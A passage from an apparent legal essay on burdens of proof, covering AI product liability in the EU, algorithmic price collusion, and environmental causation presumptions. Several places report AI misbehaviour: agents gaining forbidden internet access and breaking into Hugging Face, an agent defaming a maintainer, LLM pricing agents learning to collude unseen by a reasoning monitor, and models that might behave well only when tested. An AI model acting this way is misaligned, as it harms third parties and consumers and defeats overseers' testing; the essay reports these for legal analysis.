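It is hard to decide how safe an AI product must be. Duffourc argues, in the abstract on Legal Theory Blog, that the usual test of defect is difficult to apply to AI-driven products because they exhibit behaviour, while traditional products have static conditions. An engineer can compare a cracked axle with a sound one. The law has standards of behaviour for people and companies but, in Duffourc's view, none for products. Until courts develop some, Article 10 will sometimes require a developer to disprove a defect that nobody has defined. This is a fair objection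 to the presumption, but the lack of standards would also defeat most claimants if they had to prove the defect themselves.

### Failure rates and circumstantial evidence

Two rulings under the 1985 directive show how far the Court of Justice would let claimants rely on what had happened, or might happen, to other people.

In the Boston Scientific case of 2015, quality checks had found a potentially faulty component in certain pacemakers and implantable defibrillators. According to the law firm Michelmores, the devices were 17 to 20 times more likely to fail than normal. Surgeons replaced devices that might have kept working for years, and German health insurers sued for the cost. The Court held that when products in the same group or production series have a potential defect, a court can classify all of them as defective without proof that a particular patient's device was faulty.

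The claimants still had to show that the operations were necessary to restore the safety that patients were entitled to expect. *Strict product liability for recall of medicinal devices* (2015) explains that the Court had no doubt this was true of the pacemakers. It left the German courts to decide whether it was true of the defibrillators, because the manufacturer argued that doctors could have deactivated them instead. Noerr's *Federal Court of Justice (also) rules on product liability for medical devices* (2015) reports that the German court gave its own judgments that June.

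In Boston Scientific, the Court accepted an abnormal failure rate in place of proof about the individual product, which is close to what supporters of a statistical trigger want. But the judgment may not apply far beyond medicine. The Court relied on the devices' "abnormal potential for damage" (quoted in *Don't skip a beat*). West (2015), in *Defective Products*, read the judgment as limited to products with peculiar functions on which vulnerable people depend, though he thought claimants would inevitably try to extend it. Unlike an assistant that drafts emails, one that sick people consult about their medicines has something in common with a pacemaker.

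The other ruling concerned causation in a single patient's case. Mr W, a Frenchman, received Sanofi Pasteur's hepatitis B vaccine between late 1998 and mid-1999. His symptoms began in August 1999, and doctors diagnosed multiple sclerosis the following year. An appeal court in Paris dismissed the claim because there was no scientific consensus that the vaccine could cause the disease. France's highest civil court then asked the Court of Justice whether a judge could still find a defect and a causal link from circumstantial evidence.

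The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in 2017 that a court may infer a defect in a vaccine without medical certainty. According to *Judgment in Case C-621/15* (2017), a press release on the ruling, the evidence must be "serious, specific and consistent", and a defect must be the most plausible explanation once the court has considered the producer's arguments. A short time between vaccination and illness, no personal or family history of the disease, and a significant number of similar reports could together be enough. The Court reasoned that requiring medical certainty could make it excessively difficult, and sometimes impossible, to hold a producer liable, which would defeat the old directive's aim of sharing the risks of modern production fairly.

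This is a good argument for relaxing the standard of evidence, but reports of harm need careful handling. When millions of people receive a vaccine, some will fall ill soon afterwards by coincidence, and publicity will prompt others to report illnesses they would otherwise have put down to bad luck. Similarly, if an AI product has 100 million conversations a month, some users will come to harm soon after a conversation by coincidence.

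The Court also held that neither national legislatures nor national courts could treat causation as automatically established whenever certain predetermined facts were present, because that would undermine the rule that the victim bears the burden of proof. A judge could still infer causation from Mr W's evidence.

The new directive contains presumptions of its own, to which that objection no longer applies. But member states may not add stricter or laxer rules within the directive's scope, so France probably could not enact a law under which, say, a 50 per cent rise in harmful outputs automatically established a defect in a product liability claim. A rule of that kind would have to come from the European Union. France would have more freedom in negligence, because the directive does not affect national fault-based claims.

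### The wrong dose under Article 10

The user of the hypothetical assistant would first have to deal with an awkward precedent. In 2021 the Court of Justice considered a case in which an Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice was hurt, but the Court held that bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive's preamble likewise excludes information from the definition of a product, so the developer would argue that a wrong dose is only information. I think the user has the better argument only if the court accepts that the assistant's function is to produce answers, whereas paper does not produce the opinions printed on it.

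If the court accepts that, the user files the transcript and medical records and asks for the monthly figures, the update notes and the tests from before and after the update. The claim looks plausible, so the court orders disclosure. If the developer refuses, the court presumes a defect. If the developer complies, the user learns that reports rose from 200 to 320 and invokes the rule on excessive difficulty.

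The rise is weaker evidence of a defect than it looks. Under Article 7, a product is not defective solely because a better one is already on the market, and the developer can argue that the previous version was just a better product. The increase is also only a factor of 1.6, compared with 17 to 20 for the heart devices. The user would want more evidence from the files, such as an internal test in which the new version did badly on questions about medicines.

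Suppose the user finds it, and the court accepts that the update made the assistant defective. Illness from a wrong dose is typical of that defect, so the court must also presume causation. Yet if reports are a fair guide to harm, the update accounts for only some of the cases:

(320 − 200) / 320 = 37.5 per cent

The developer can point out that the other 62.5 per cent would probably have happened anyway. Whether this rebuts the presumption depends on the standard of proof. A court that decides on what is more likely than not would probably find for the developer, while a court that must be nearly convinced that the presumption is false would probably find for the user. If all 320 people sued with the same evidence, the developer would pay none of them in a country that uses the first standard and all of them in a country that uses the second, although the update had harmed about 120 of them.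 The problem would hardly arise with the heart devices, because at 17 times the normal failure rate, about 94 per cent of failures are due to the defect.

The user could avoid the subtraction by arguing that the assistant was defective all along because it gave any wrong doses, so every wrong dose resulted from the defect. But the update would then no longer matter, and the user would have to persuade the court that people are entitled to expect fewer than two reports in a million conversations.

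### Defects that nobody could have discovered

A developer that fails to rebut the presumptions can still rely on the defences in Article 11, which it has to prove. These include showing that it never put the product on the market or into service, or that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. Article 11 withdraws the second defence where the defect comes from software, an update or the lack of a necessary safety update, as long as these are within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer has control if it can supply updates. The assistant's developer therefore could not escape liability by showing that the fault appeared two years after launch. The inference in the American AI LEAD Act, by contrast, depends on a defect at the time of sale or distribution.

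The development-risk defence matters most for emergent behaviour. Under this defence, a producer is not liable if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The preamble refers to the most advanced knowledge accessible, so its own staff's ignorance does not excuse a developer. For software, the relevant period lasts as long as the manufacturer controls the product. If, six months after launch, researchers publish a way to detect the defect, a developer still updating the product can no longer rely on what was known at launch.

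The argument for the defence is that nobody can take precautions against an undiscoverable danger and insurers struggle to price one, but critics can object that the person harmed could not have discovered it either. Article 18 lets member states keep existing laws that exclude the defence, and add exclusions for specific categories of product if the new exclusions are proportionate and in the public interest.

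The scope of the defence depends on what counts as discovering a defect. In 2001 the English High Court heard claims from people who had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. Doctors had known that some blood carried the infection, but for part of the period they had no test to identify the infected bags. The judge held that the defence was not available once the risk was known, even if nobody could find the defect in a particular bag. On that reasoning, a developer that knows its models sometimes invent doses could not use the defence merely because it couldn't predict which conversations would go wrong.

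Behaviour of a kind nobody had seen before is a better candidate. Even then, a developer would have to show that the defect itself was undiscoverable, not just its cause. Anthropic never found a definitive root cause for its models' biased reasoning, but it found the bias by rereading records it already had. OpenAI had noticed some of its agents' forbidden internet access weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. If the models had been products on the European market, neither company could easily have argued that there was no scientific means of detecting the behaviour.

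### National law and the British proposal

A directive takes effect mainly through national legislation, and a claimant usually cannot enforce one directly against a private company. Someone injured in a country that misses the 9 December 2026 deadline may therefore have to rely on the old national law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

The new rules apply to products that go on the market or into service after 8 December 2026, a date settled by a correction in May 2026. The 1985 directive still governs anything marketed earlier. This is a problem for software that launches once and then changes every few weeks. If the assistant went on sale in 2025 and the harmful update came in 2027, the user might have to argue that the update had turned it into a new product to rely on the new rules. The new directive's definition of a substantial modification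 gives that argument some support. Where safety law sets no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and increases the risk. A routine update that made answers about medicines slightly worse might not qualify.

The United Kingdom is generally no longer bound by EU legislation, but Northern Ireland will adopt the new directive by the same deadline, according to CMS's *Product Liability reform*. In England and Wales, the Law Commission, an official body that recommends changes to the law, is reviewing the Consumer Protection Act 1987. Its *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) ask whether the Act's definition of a product should include software. The law firm Freshfields quotes them as describing the present regime as "no longer fit for purpose" and asking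 whether the claimant's burden of proof is "too onerous".

The Law Commission opened a consultation on product liability on 8 October 2026. Its *Product liability* page lists provisional proposals, including a definition of "product" that covers AI systems, a rebuttable presumption of defect, and a "risk-sharing mechanism" for cases with exceptional evidential difficulties. The Commission would keep the existing defences and update them for digital products. The consultation closes on 14 January 2027, and the Commission expects to report in late 2027.

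Risk-sharing could be the more interesting idea for AI. If it means dividing the loss according to the probabilities, the assistant's user would recover 37.5 per cent of the damages instead of everything or nothing. The developer would then pay for roughly the harm its update had done, and nobody would have to identify the 120 people affected. However, each of those people would be undercompensated, and the other 200 would receive money for harm the update did not cause.

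### The harms left out

Only natural persons can claim under the EU directive, and only for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and loss or corruption of data. The directive excludes property used only for professional purposes, and data used for professional purposes. Claimants can recover earnings lost because of an injury, but not pure economic loss, which is financial loss without injury or property damage. The preamble also rules out claims based on discrimination or a breach of privacy alone.

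These exclusions matter more for AI than for physical goods, because software often does harm without physically injuring anyone. Hugging Face is a company, so it could not have claimed under the directive even if OpenAI's models had been on sale in Europe. Scott Shambaugh, the maintainer whom an agent defamed, would have needed a medically recognised psychological injury to claim. A person whom a lending system wrongly rejects has no claim under the directive either.

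In September 2022 the European Commission published another proposal for such cases, a draft AI Liability Directive that would have applied to fault-based claims for any damage that national law compensates. Its central provision was a rebuttable presumption of causation. The claimant had to prove that the defendant had breached a legal duty meant to prevent the damage, and that the AI system's output, or its failure to produce one, had caused the damage. If the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the output, the court would presume that it had. For systems outside the AI Act's high-risk category, the presumption applied only if the court thought causation excessively difficult to prove.

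Suppose the developer of a lender's AI system had skipped a legally required bias test. Under the draft, a rejected applicant would not have had to explain how the missing test led to the refusal. The applicant would still have had to prove the breach, because the draft presumed fault only when a defendant disobeyed an order to disclose or preserve evidence about a high-risk system. A rise in wrongful refusals would not by itself have triggered any presumption.

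The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. National fault rules therefore still govern the harms that the Product Liability Directive leaves out. Britain may address one of these harms, cyber breaches. Martin (2026), in *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*, reports that the government promised in its October budget to hold a consultation in 2027 on who should be liable for them, which would build on the Law Commission's review.

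Higher prices are another purely economic loss. If landlords' pricing programs learn not to undercut one another, a tenant who pays 30 euros a month too much as a result has suffered no injury or property damage and would have to rely on competition law.

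## Presuming collusion from the pattern of prices

The tenant would have to prove more than a high rent, because competition law (antitrust law in the United States) does not forbid high prices as such. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American statute, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" that restrict competition. It is therefore illegal for two landlords to agree to raise their rents, but legal for each to read the other's advertisements and decide not to undercut them, even though their tenants may pay just as much.

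When firms match each other's prices without agreeing to, lawyers call it conscious parallelism and economists call it tacit collusion. Courts have spent decades deciding whether a suspicious pattern in prices is enough to make a company explain itself, and they have nearly always required further evidence.

### Why firms may match each other's prices

Parallel prices alone are weak evidence of collusion. When crude oil gets more expensive, every petrol station in town charges more, whether or not the owners have ever met. A court would also struggle to decide what to order. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, quote Stephen Breyer, who wrote as an appeals judge in 1988 that it was "close to impossible to devise a judicially enforceable remedy". A firm with only a few competitors cannot sensibly set a price without considering how they will react, and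 a judge can hardly order it to ignore them.

If a claimant proves parallel prices and a plus factor, American courts may infer an agreement but do not have to. A plus factor is a further fact that tends to rule out independent action. A common example is conduct that would hurt a firm unless its rivals did the same, such as raising prices while its warehouses are full.

Judges could tolerate tacit collusion partly because people find it difficult. Each seller has to guess which high price the others have in mind and can gain by undercutting them. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), a position paper by machine-learning researchers, argues that the law's tolerance depends on this difficulty and that AI agents remove it.

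### Programs that learn not to compete

Much of the debate goes back to an experiment by Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello, published in 2020 as *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. They had simulated sellers set prices by Q-learning, a method in which a program estimates how profitable each price is in each situation and updates the estimate after every round. The programs had access to past prices but could not communicate, and nobody had programmed them to cooperate. The sellers typically earned profits 70 to 90 per cent of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level.

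The researchers then forced one program to cut its price. The other program responded by cutting its own, and over the following rounds both prices returned to roughly their earlier levels. This looks like a cartel punishing a member that cheats, although no one had programmed either one to punish price cuts.

Other economists doubt this interpretation. Hartline and colleagues cite one group that re-examined the method and thought the simulations were not enough evidence that such programs systematically learn to collude. They cite another that found high prices could result from the programs exploring too few alternatives. The programs also needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn, which would take centuries if they set one price a day.

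Language models start with some knowledge of business, so they can learn to keep prices high quickly. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had agents based on GPT-4 set prices in a simulated market. The agents were told only to seek long-run profit and could keep notes between rounds, and they soon charged more than the competitive price. Small changes in the instructions, none of which mentioned collusion, affected how far prices rose above that level.

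The 2026 position paper repeated the experiment with models that reason in writing before they answer. Two sellers each paid $1 to produce a unit. If each had chosen its most profitable price given the other's, both would have charged $1.473. A monopolist that owned both would have charged $1.925. The researchers measured collusion by the profit gain:

profit gain = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N)

Here π is a seller's average profit, π_N is its profit under competition and π_M is its profit under monopoly, so a gain of 0 means full competition and a gain of 1 means full monopoly. Over 20 runs of 300 rounds each, a small DeepSeek model earned an average of $27.36 a round, against $22.30 under competition and $33.75 under monopoly, which gives a gain of 5.06 / 11.45 = 0.44.

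| Model | Instruction | Average price | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small DeepSeek model | Maximise profit | $1.669 | 0.442 |
| Small DeepSeek model | Maximise profit but avoid collusion | $1.900 | 0.188 |
| GPT-5.4 | Maximise profit | $1.554 | 0.202 |
| GPT-5.4 | Maximise profit but avoid collusion | $1.474 | 0.000 |

Telling the small model not to collude left both buyers and sellers worse off. It charged nearly the monopoly price, but so erratically that the sellers earned less than before. GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, priced competitively when told not to collude. The paper's claim that instructions cannot prevent collusion therefore holds for the small model but not for GPT-5.4. Even the small model colluded less when there were three sellers, with a gain of 0.154.

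The researchers could move the profit gain anywhere from 0.013 to 0.781 by adjusting the small model's internal activity. Across that range, a second model that read the sellers' written reasoning estimated the probability of collusion at 32 to 34 per cent. A claimant who had to prove collusion might therefore obtain such reasoning through disclosure and find nothing incriminating in it, however high the prices had been.

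The best-known evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, which Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu studied in a 2024 article. Pricing software became widely available to the stations in 2017. The researchers did not know which stations had bought it, so they inferred this from abrupt shifts in behaviour, such as more frequent price changes. Margins rose at stations with nearby competitors but not at local monopolies. In markets with two stations, margins rose only if both had adopted the software, and the rise was 28 per cent in the 2020 version of the study.

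A monopolist has no competition to soften, so this pattern is hard to explain by better forecasting alone. But the study does not show how the software worked. Ramos Zaga (2026), in *Colusión algorítmica autónoma bajo el artículo 101 TFUE*, treats the pattern as evidence that learning algorithms coordinate by themselves. Harrington (2026), in *A Data Analytics Company as the Hub in a Hub-and-Spoke Cartel*, describes the software as a third party's, so rival stations may have been taking advice from the same supplier. The result for drivers is the same either way, but the law treats a shared adviser quite differently from two programs whose only information about each other is their prices.

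### Shared pricing software in American courts

The first American appeal on shared pricing software concerned hotels on the Las Vegas Strip. Guests alleged that the hotels had all licensed the same software from Cendyn and that room prices had risen as a result. The hotels had adopted it one after another between 2004 and about 2014. They could reject its price recommendations, though Cendyn allegedly advertised that clients accepted 90 per cent of them.

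In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025), the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of the case. It held that competitors do not restrain trade merely by choosing the same supplier, even if higher prices follow. It compared Cendyn to a market research firm that tells several hotels that gamblers like to sleep late. Each hotel might then charge for a late check-out, but they would all still want to take guests from each other.

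The guests made the case easier for the hotels by dropping, on appeal, their claim that the hotels had agreed among themselves to follow Cendyn's advice, and by never alleging that Cendyn used one hotel's confidential data to advise another. The Ninth Circuit noted that such sharing might change the analysis, and left open what would happen if a firm gave a supplier binding control over the firm's prices.

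The Justice Department had argued for a broader rule. According to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Implications of Algorithmic Pricing* (2025), it told the court that a shared algorithm can break the law even if competitors charge different prices, and that firms can accept an invitation to collude just by signing up with the same provider. The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion* objected that the ruling would exempt a common practice that experts agree can raise prices. The Supreme Court declined to review the case. So in the western states that the Ninth Circuit covers, a claimant who can point only to shared software followed by higher prices will not reach the stage of demanding the defendant's documents.

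The Justice Department made a different allegation against RealPage, which sells rent-setting software to landlords. It alleged that landlords were sharing private information through the software. On 24 November 2025 the department announced a proposed settlement, subject to public comment and a court's approval (Department of Justice, 2025). Reuters reported in *Realpage agrees to limit data collecting to settle DOJ rental price fixing* (2025) that RealPage had accepted a monitor for three years. Any private data it uses to train its models must be at least 12 months old, and it may not report rents for any area smaller than a state, according to Baker McKenzie's *Department of Justice Reaches Proposed Settlement with RealPage*. It also may not survey landlords for such data (Department of Justice, 2025). The settlement contains no fine and no finding of wrongdoing. A month earlier, 26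 landlords and property managers had agreed to pay more than $141 million to settle a related suit by tenants.

These terms deal with the flow of private data, so a program that learned from public advertisements alone how to keep rents high could comply with nearly all of them.

California has made claims under its antitrust law easier to bring. A claimant now has to allege only facts that make an agreement plausible, not facts that tend to rule out independent action. The change does not alter the burden of proof at trial. New York has prohibited landlords from using software that coordinates rents among owners.

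U.S. Senator Amy Klobuchar introduced the Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act in 2024 and again in 2025. She says it would require courts to presume an agreement when direct competitors share competitively sensitive information through a pricing algorithm to raise prices. Because the presumption depends on this sharing, it would not apply to programs that learn separately from public prices. The bill faces the same January deadline as the AI LEAD Act.

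### European presumptions that start from contact

European law already contains a presumption against firms suspected of collusion, but the authority must first prove some contact between them. Ramos Zaga traces the presumption to the EU Court of Justice's *Anic* judgment. Once the authority has proved that competitors exchanged information for an anticompetitive purpose, the Court presumes that those still active in the market used it when they set their prices. This makes sense because managers who know a rival's plans can rarely disregard them. A firm can rebut the presumption by showing that it acted independently.

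In *Eturas* (2016), the contact was a notice sent through a booking platform that Lithuanian travel agencies shared. In it, the platform's administrator told the agencies that it was capping discounts. The Court held that an agency that knew of the notice and did not publicly distance itself could be liable. It also held that a court could not conclude that an agency knew of the notice merely because the administrator had sent it, since that would conflict with the presumption of innocence.

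If competitors have not been in contact, the authority has only their prices as evidence of collusion. In the *Wood Pulp* case, the Court held that parallel conduct does not prove collusion unless collusion is the only plausible explanation. When two pricing programs have each learned not to undercut the other, that learning is another explanation, and it is the true one. Stronger evidence that the programs learned independently therefore makes a finding of collusion against their owners less likely.

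### A presumption triggered by prices

Ramos Zaga wants European courts to presume collusion from the behaviour of prices. The authority would first have to establish all three of his conditions.

- **Sustained high prices.** Prices stay well above the competitive level for longer than ordinary adjustments or changes in cost can explain. He suggests finding the moment of change with the statistical method of the German petrol study.
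- **A synchronised response to shocks.** When costs or demand change suddenly, the firms' prices move at the same time and by similar amounts.
- **No plausible alternative explanation.** The authority has ruled out innocent causes, such as following a price leader or responding to a new regulation.

The firms would then have to prove that they had installed safeguards against collusion. It would not be enough to show that nobody had instructed the program to collude, since programs can learn to do so without instruction. The firms would need audited technical records of safeguards such as limits on what the program was rewarded for, tests like the forced price cut in the 2020 experiment, or monitoring that could detect and correct a drift towards high prices. The safeguards would also have to be reasonably effective in practice.

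There is a good case for this. Customers lose as much when pricing programs learn to collude as when firms agree in secret, and the firm that chose to use the program is better placed than any outsider to test and change it. The burden would also be hard to trigger, since a sudden price rise would not be enough and the authority would have to address innocent explanations before the firm had to prove anything. A firm that had taken real precautions would know in advance how to clear itself.

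Ramos Zaga's proposal would reverse the burden of proof, since the firms would have to prove their safeguards, and it would change the substance of Article 101, though he presents it as a purely procedural, rebuttable presumption. He himself argues that the gap in the law is not one of evidence, because independent learning involves no contact for investigators to find. *Anic* lets a court presume the probable effect of a meeting that took place. His rule would have a court treat firms as though they had colluded, even when everyone accepts that they never communicated, unless they had installed safeguards. That would create a new duty to install safeguards, which may be desirable, but a court that created it through the law of evidence would be legislating. He replies that rewriting Article 101 would be slow and could unsettle the rest of competition law.

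The position paper on reasoning agents would go further, by presuming that such agents will collude and requiring firms to show through certification that they will not before using them in a market. This presumption would apply to any use of such an agent, whatever happened to prices. It seems too broad given GPT-5.4's results, since adding one sentence to the model's instructions was enough to bring its price to the competitive level.

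### A test on the seller's own data

A firm that has to prove its innocence needs some way to do it. Hartline and colleagues offer a statistical test that a seller can pass without revealing its program's code and whatever its competitors are doing. The idea is that an honest seller charges what is best for itself, given the prices around it. A colluding seller passes up profit that it could make by undercutting. The test measures the profit passed up, which the researchers call regret:

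R(σ, c) = (1/T) Σₜ [(σ(pₜ) − c) · xₜ(σ(pₜ)) − (pₜ − c) · xₜ(pₜ)]

In each of T rounds, the seller charges a price pₜ, and xₜ(p) is the quantity it would sell in that round at price p. Each unit costs the seller c. The rule σ replaces each price the seller used with another, for example "whenever you charged $1.925, charge $1.66 instead". The formula gives the average extra profit per round the seller would have made by following the rule, and the seller's regret is the average extra profit from the best possible rule. The rule can treat each price separately because a seller might compete honestly for poorer customers while colluding on the rest.

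The market in the reasoning-agent experiments can serve as an example. Suppose that both sellers hold the same price in every round, and ask how much one of them could gain by changing its price while the other stayed put. The researchers' demand formula gives these results for a cost of $1:

| Both sellers charge | Profit per round | Best price for one seller alone | Profit at that price | Regret |
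|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.473 (competition) | $22.30 | $1.473 | $22.30 | $0 |
| $1.554 | $25.55 | $1.51 | $25.76 | $0.21 |
| $1.669 | $29.52 | $1.56 | $30.79 | $1.27 |
| $1.925 (monopoly) | $33.75 | $1.66 | $41.17 | $7.42 |

At the monopoly price, each seller gives up $7.42 of profit a round, which an independent seller would have no reason to do. As the price falls, this forgone profit, or regret, shrinks much faster than the overcharge. At $1.554, the average price GPT-5.4 set when told simply to maximise profit, customers overpay by 8 cents a unit, but the seller's regret is under 1 per cent of its profit. The test is therefore much better at detecting a full cartel than a mild one.

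The regulator does not know what the seller would have sold at other prices, so the program has to try every price occasionally, at random, and record the probability of choosing each one. If it charges a price 2 per cent of the time, the test counts each sale at that price fifty times. The seller passes if its estimated regret plus a margin for error is no more than twice the level the regulator tolerates.

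The margin for error is a serious practical problem because shrinking it can take a huge amount of data. Suppose a seller has ten possible prices and uses each at least 1 per cent of the time. The formula in the paper requires nearly 7 billion rounds to get the margin down to 5 per cent of the highest price with 95 per cent confidence, and no petrol station will ever set that many prices. This is a worst-case guarantee, so fewer rounds may be enough with real data. A 2025 refinement by Hartline, Wang and Zhang drops the requirement to try every price.

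The regulator does not know the seller's cost either, so the test uses the cost within a plausible range that is most favourable to the seller, which dishonest sellers can exploit. In the example, a seller with a cost of $1.53 would have charged $1.925 without colluding. Unless the regulator can rule out a cost that high, two sellers with costs of $1 who collude to charge $1.925 will pass. Hartline and colleagues accept this, arguing that courts cannot know what human sellers are thinking either.

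Failing the test does not prove collusion, since a seller may also fail because its program is badly designed or has not experimented enough. The test works well as a defence because an honest firm with plenty of data can pass it. But if failing it triggered liability, incompetent firms would be held liable along with guilty ones.

### When honest firms look like a cartel

Competing firms can easily satisfy some of Ramos Zaga's triggers. He expects competitors to respond to a shock one after another, and colluding programs to respond together within milliseconds. But if petrol stations all use software that reads the same wholesale price, their prices will move together however fiercely they compete. Synchronised prices are therefore weaker evidence of collusion than they were when people had to change prices by hand.

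Sustained high prices are better evidence, but using them requires an estimate of the competitive price. In the experiments, the researchers knew it was $1.473 because they had written the demand formula themselves. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* concedes that collusion cannot be measured this way in real markets, where nobody knows the formula. An authority that sets its estimate too low will see collusion where there is none. False positives are a problem for statistical triggers in general, but the problem is worse here because the baseline is itself an estimate.

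The presumption could also fall on the wrong firm. If two petrol stations collude, an honest third station can charge more too, and its prices will stay high and move with theirs. The price pattern does not identify who caused it. The regret test helps because it is applied to each seller separately, and the honest station should pass. The station may still have trouble proving that it had safeguards. If it rents its software, it is a deployer and probably cannot inspect or change what the program was rewarded for. Only the developer can, but Ramos Zaga's presumption falls on the firms whose prices converged.

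Sethi, in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, replies that algorithms solve the old problems of proof and remedy. An expert can look for collusive rules in a program's code, or test a learning program in a simulated market to see whether the program rewards high prices and punishes low ones, whereas nobody can rerun a manager's decision. A court can then order the firm to stop using a collusive program without telling it what to charge. Sethi would count the use of such a program as the extra fact that turns lawful parallel pricing into an unlawful agreement, in effect a new plus factor.

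This is persuasive on remedy, and GPT-5.4's compliance with instructions suggests that the change a court ordered could sometimes be very small. The answer on proof is weaker. Hartline and colleagues point out that simulations can cover only a tiny share of the situations a program will meet, and the position paper adds that a model might detect that it was being tested and behave well only during the test. Volkswagen's engineers programmed its diesel cars to do something similar in emissions tests. Inspecting the code works for simple hand-written rules but reveals little about a large neural network.

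Harrington proposes a more practical test for firms that share a pricing adviser. If they have agreed to use its algorithm to raise prices, their prices should rise as more of their competitors sign up; otherwise, their average price should stay about the same. Claimants can sometimes check this from public data before seeing any of the defendants' documents. Harrington thinks that a shared adviser and prices that rise with its share of the market could together be enough to get past a motion to dismiss. He rejects a plus factor that many claimants rely on, the argument that no firm would give an adviser its confidential data unless its rivals did too. A firm might do so simply because the adviser is good at setting prices.

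Harrington's test would not reverse the burden of proof, since the claimant would still have to prove the agreement. It must also be applied carefully, because landlords may adopt software first in cities where rents are about to rise anyway. It is still the most useful of these ideas for an overcharged tenant, provided the landlords all bought their software from the same company. If each landlord had its own program that learned separately, the test would not apply, and under present law the tenant would probably lose even with a perfect record of how the programs had learned.

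## Presuming that a hazardous activity caused the damage

The overcharged tenant has to prove an agreement as well as a loss, whereas environmental law often bases liability on the damage itself. In Germany, the owner of a listed industrial plant must pay for injuries that its emissions cause, however carefully it ran the plant. Dutch mining law and Chinese pollution law work similarly. Since fault doesn't matter, the parties mostly argue about causation, such as whether a factory's fumes or a drought killed the trees next door.

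A neighbour of a factory can rarely prove that it caused the damage, while the factory's owner has records of what it released and when. Several legislatures have therefore told courts to presume that a hazardous activity caused the damage unless the operator shows otherwise. One argument for this, also made about products, is that it is fair for whoever profits from a hazard to bear a loss that nobody can explain. Another is that an operator who expects to have to answer for damage can take measurements before starting work, when they are still possible. Similarly, a developer can measure how an AI assistant behaves before updating it.

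### Four presumptions compared

| Scheme | Trigger | Presumed fact | Rebuttal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, Environmental Liability Act | A listed plant was capable of causing the damage in the circumstances | The plant caused it | The plant ran properly, or something else could have caused the damage |
| Pennsylvania, oil and gas law | Pollution of a water supply within 2,500 feet of an unconventional gas well and 12 months of the work | The well's operator is responsible | One of five defences, such as a survey showing that the pollution came before the drilling |
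| Netherlands, Groningen gas field | Damage to a building of a kind that ground movement from gas extraction could cause | Gas extraction caused it | Proof that it did not |
| China, Civil Code | A dispute over pollution or ecological damage | The defendant's act caused the damage | Proof that there is no causal link |

The German presumption takes the most work to trigger. Under section 6 of the *Umwelthaftungsgesetz* (1990), the court considers how the plant operates, what it released and in what concentration, the weather, and the time, place and pattern of the damage. Section 8 lets the claimant demand much of this information from the owner if there is already some evidence that the plant caused the damage.

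The claimant can easily lose the presumption. It does not apply if the owner complied with its permit and other operating duties and nothing went wrong at the plant. Where the rules prescribe inspections, the court must presume compliance if the owner carried them out at the relevant time and they revealed no breach. Under section 7, the presumption also lapses if some other circumstance could have caused the damage, and the owner does not have to prove that it did. If two factories are suspected, neither can defeat the presumption by blaming the other, because the other circumstance has to be something besides the suspected plants. Without the presumption, the claimant can still try to prove causation in the ordinary way. The Act also caps an owner's liability for each release at €85 million for deaths and injuries and another €85 million for property damage.

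Pennsylvania's presumption is more mechanical. It dates from an earlier statute, *58 Pa. Stat. § 601.208*, which covered water supplies within 1,000 feet of a well for six months. The operator had to "affirmatively prove" a defence. In 2012 the state widened the limits for unconventional wells, which mostly extract gas from shale by fracturing the rock. According to draft guidance from the state's environmental regulator, Pennsylvania DEP (2018), any one of five defences is enough. The operator can show that the pollution was there before drilling, that the landowner refused to let it take samples, that the water supply is too far away, that the pollution came too late, or that something else caused it.

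The first two defences give both sides a reason to test the water before drilling begins. Most operators under the older law had an independent laboratory test every drinking water supply inside the limit, and landowners who refused testing risked losing the presumption. Landowners may not need to sue. Under *25 Pa. Code § 78a.51*, the regulator must start investigating a complaint within 10 days and decide it within 45, and it can rely on the presumption when it orders the operator to fix the problem.

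The presumption in the Dutch law, *Wet bewijsvermoeden gaswinning Groningen* (2016), takes much stronger evidence to rebut than the German one. The operator was already liable without fault, so the law only had to address causation. If a house has the sort of crack an earthquake could produce, the operator must show that gas extraction did not cause it. The Dutch Supreme Court held in 2019 that raising doubt about the cause is not enough, but that the operator can rebut the presumption by making another explanation sufficiently plausible. The law therefore reverses the burden of proof in the sense used earlier for fault, but only for causation.

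### What happened in Groningen

The Raad van State (2024), the council that advises the Dutch government on legislation, explains why the legislature singled out Groningen for the presumption. Since 1993 nobody had disputed that gas extraction was causing the region's earthquakes. Experts had examined large numbers of damaged buildings and usually found that earthquakes had caused the damage. If most of the cracks with a known cause came from earthquakes, a similar crack of unknown cause probably did too. The legislature intended the presumption for this "grey area" and accepted that the operator would sometimes pay for damage it had not caused.

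The scale of the claims is very large for such a small region. From 2018 to October 2024, the public institute that handles them dealt with 252,724 reports of physical damage and paid out €1.47 billion, or about €5,800 a report. Dashboard Groningen's *Staat van Groningen Noord-Drenthe 2026* (2026) gives a broader count, which appears to include other compensation, such as payments for distress. It lists almost 657,000 applications since 2018, of which the authorities granted 64 per cent, at a cost of about €3.1 billion. People filed 129,000 of those applications in 2025, after the gas field had closed. Earthquakes have continued, and Instituut Mijnbouwschade Groningen's *IMG Jaarverslag 2025* (2026) reports almost 4,000 new claims in the ten days after one of magnitude 3.4 in November 2025.

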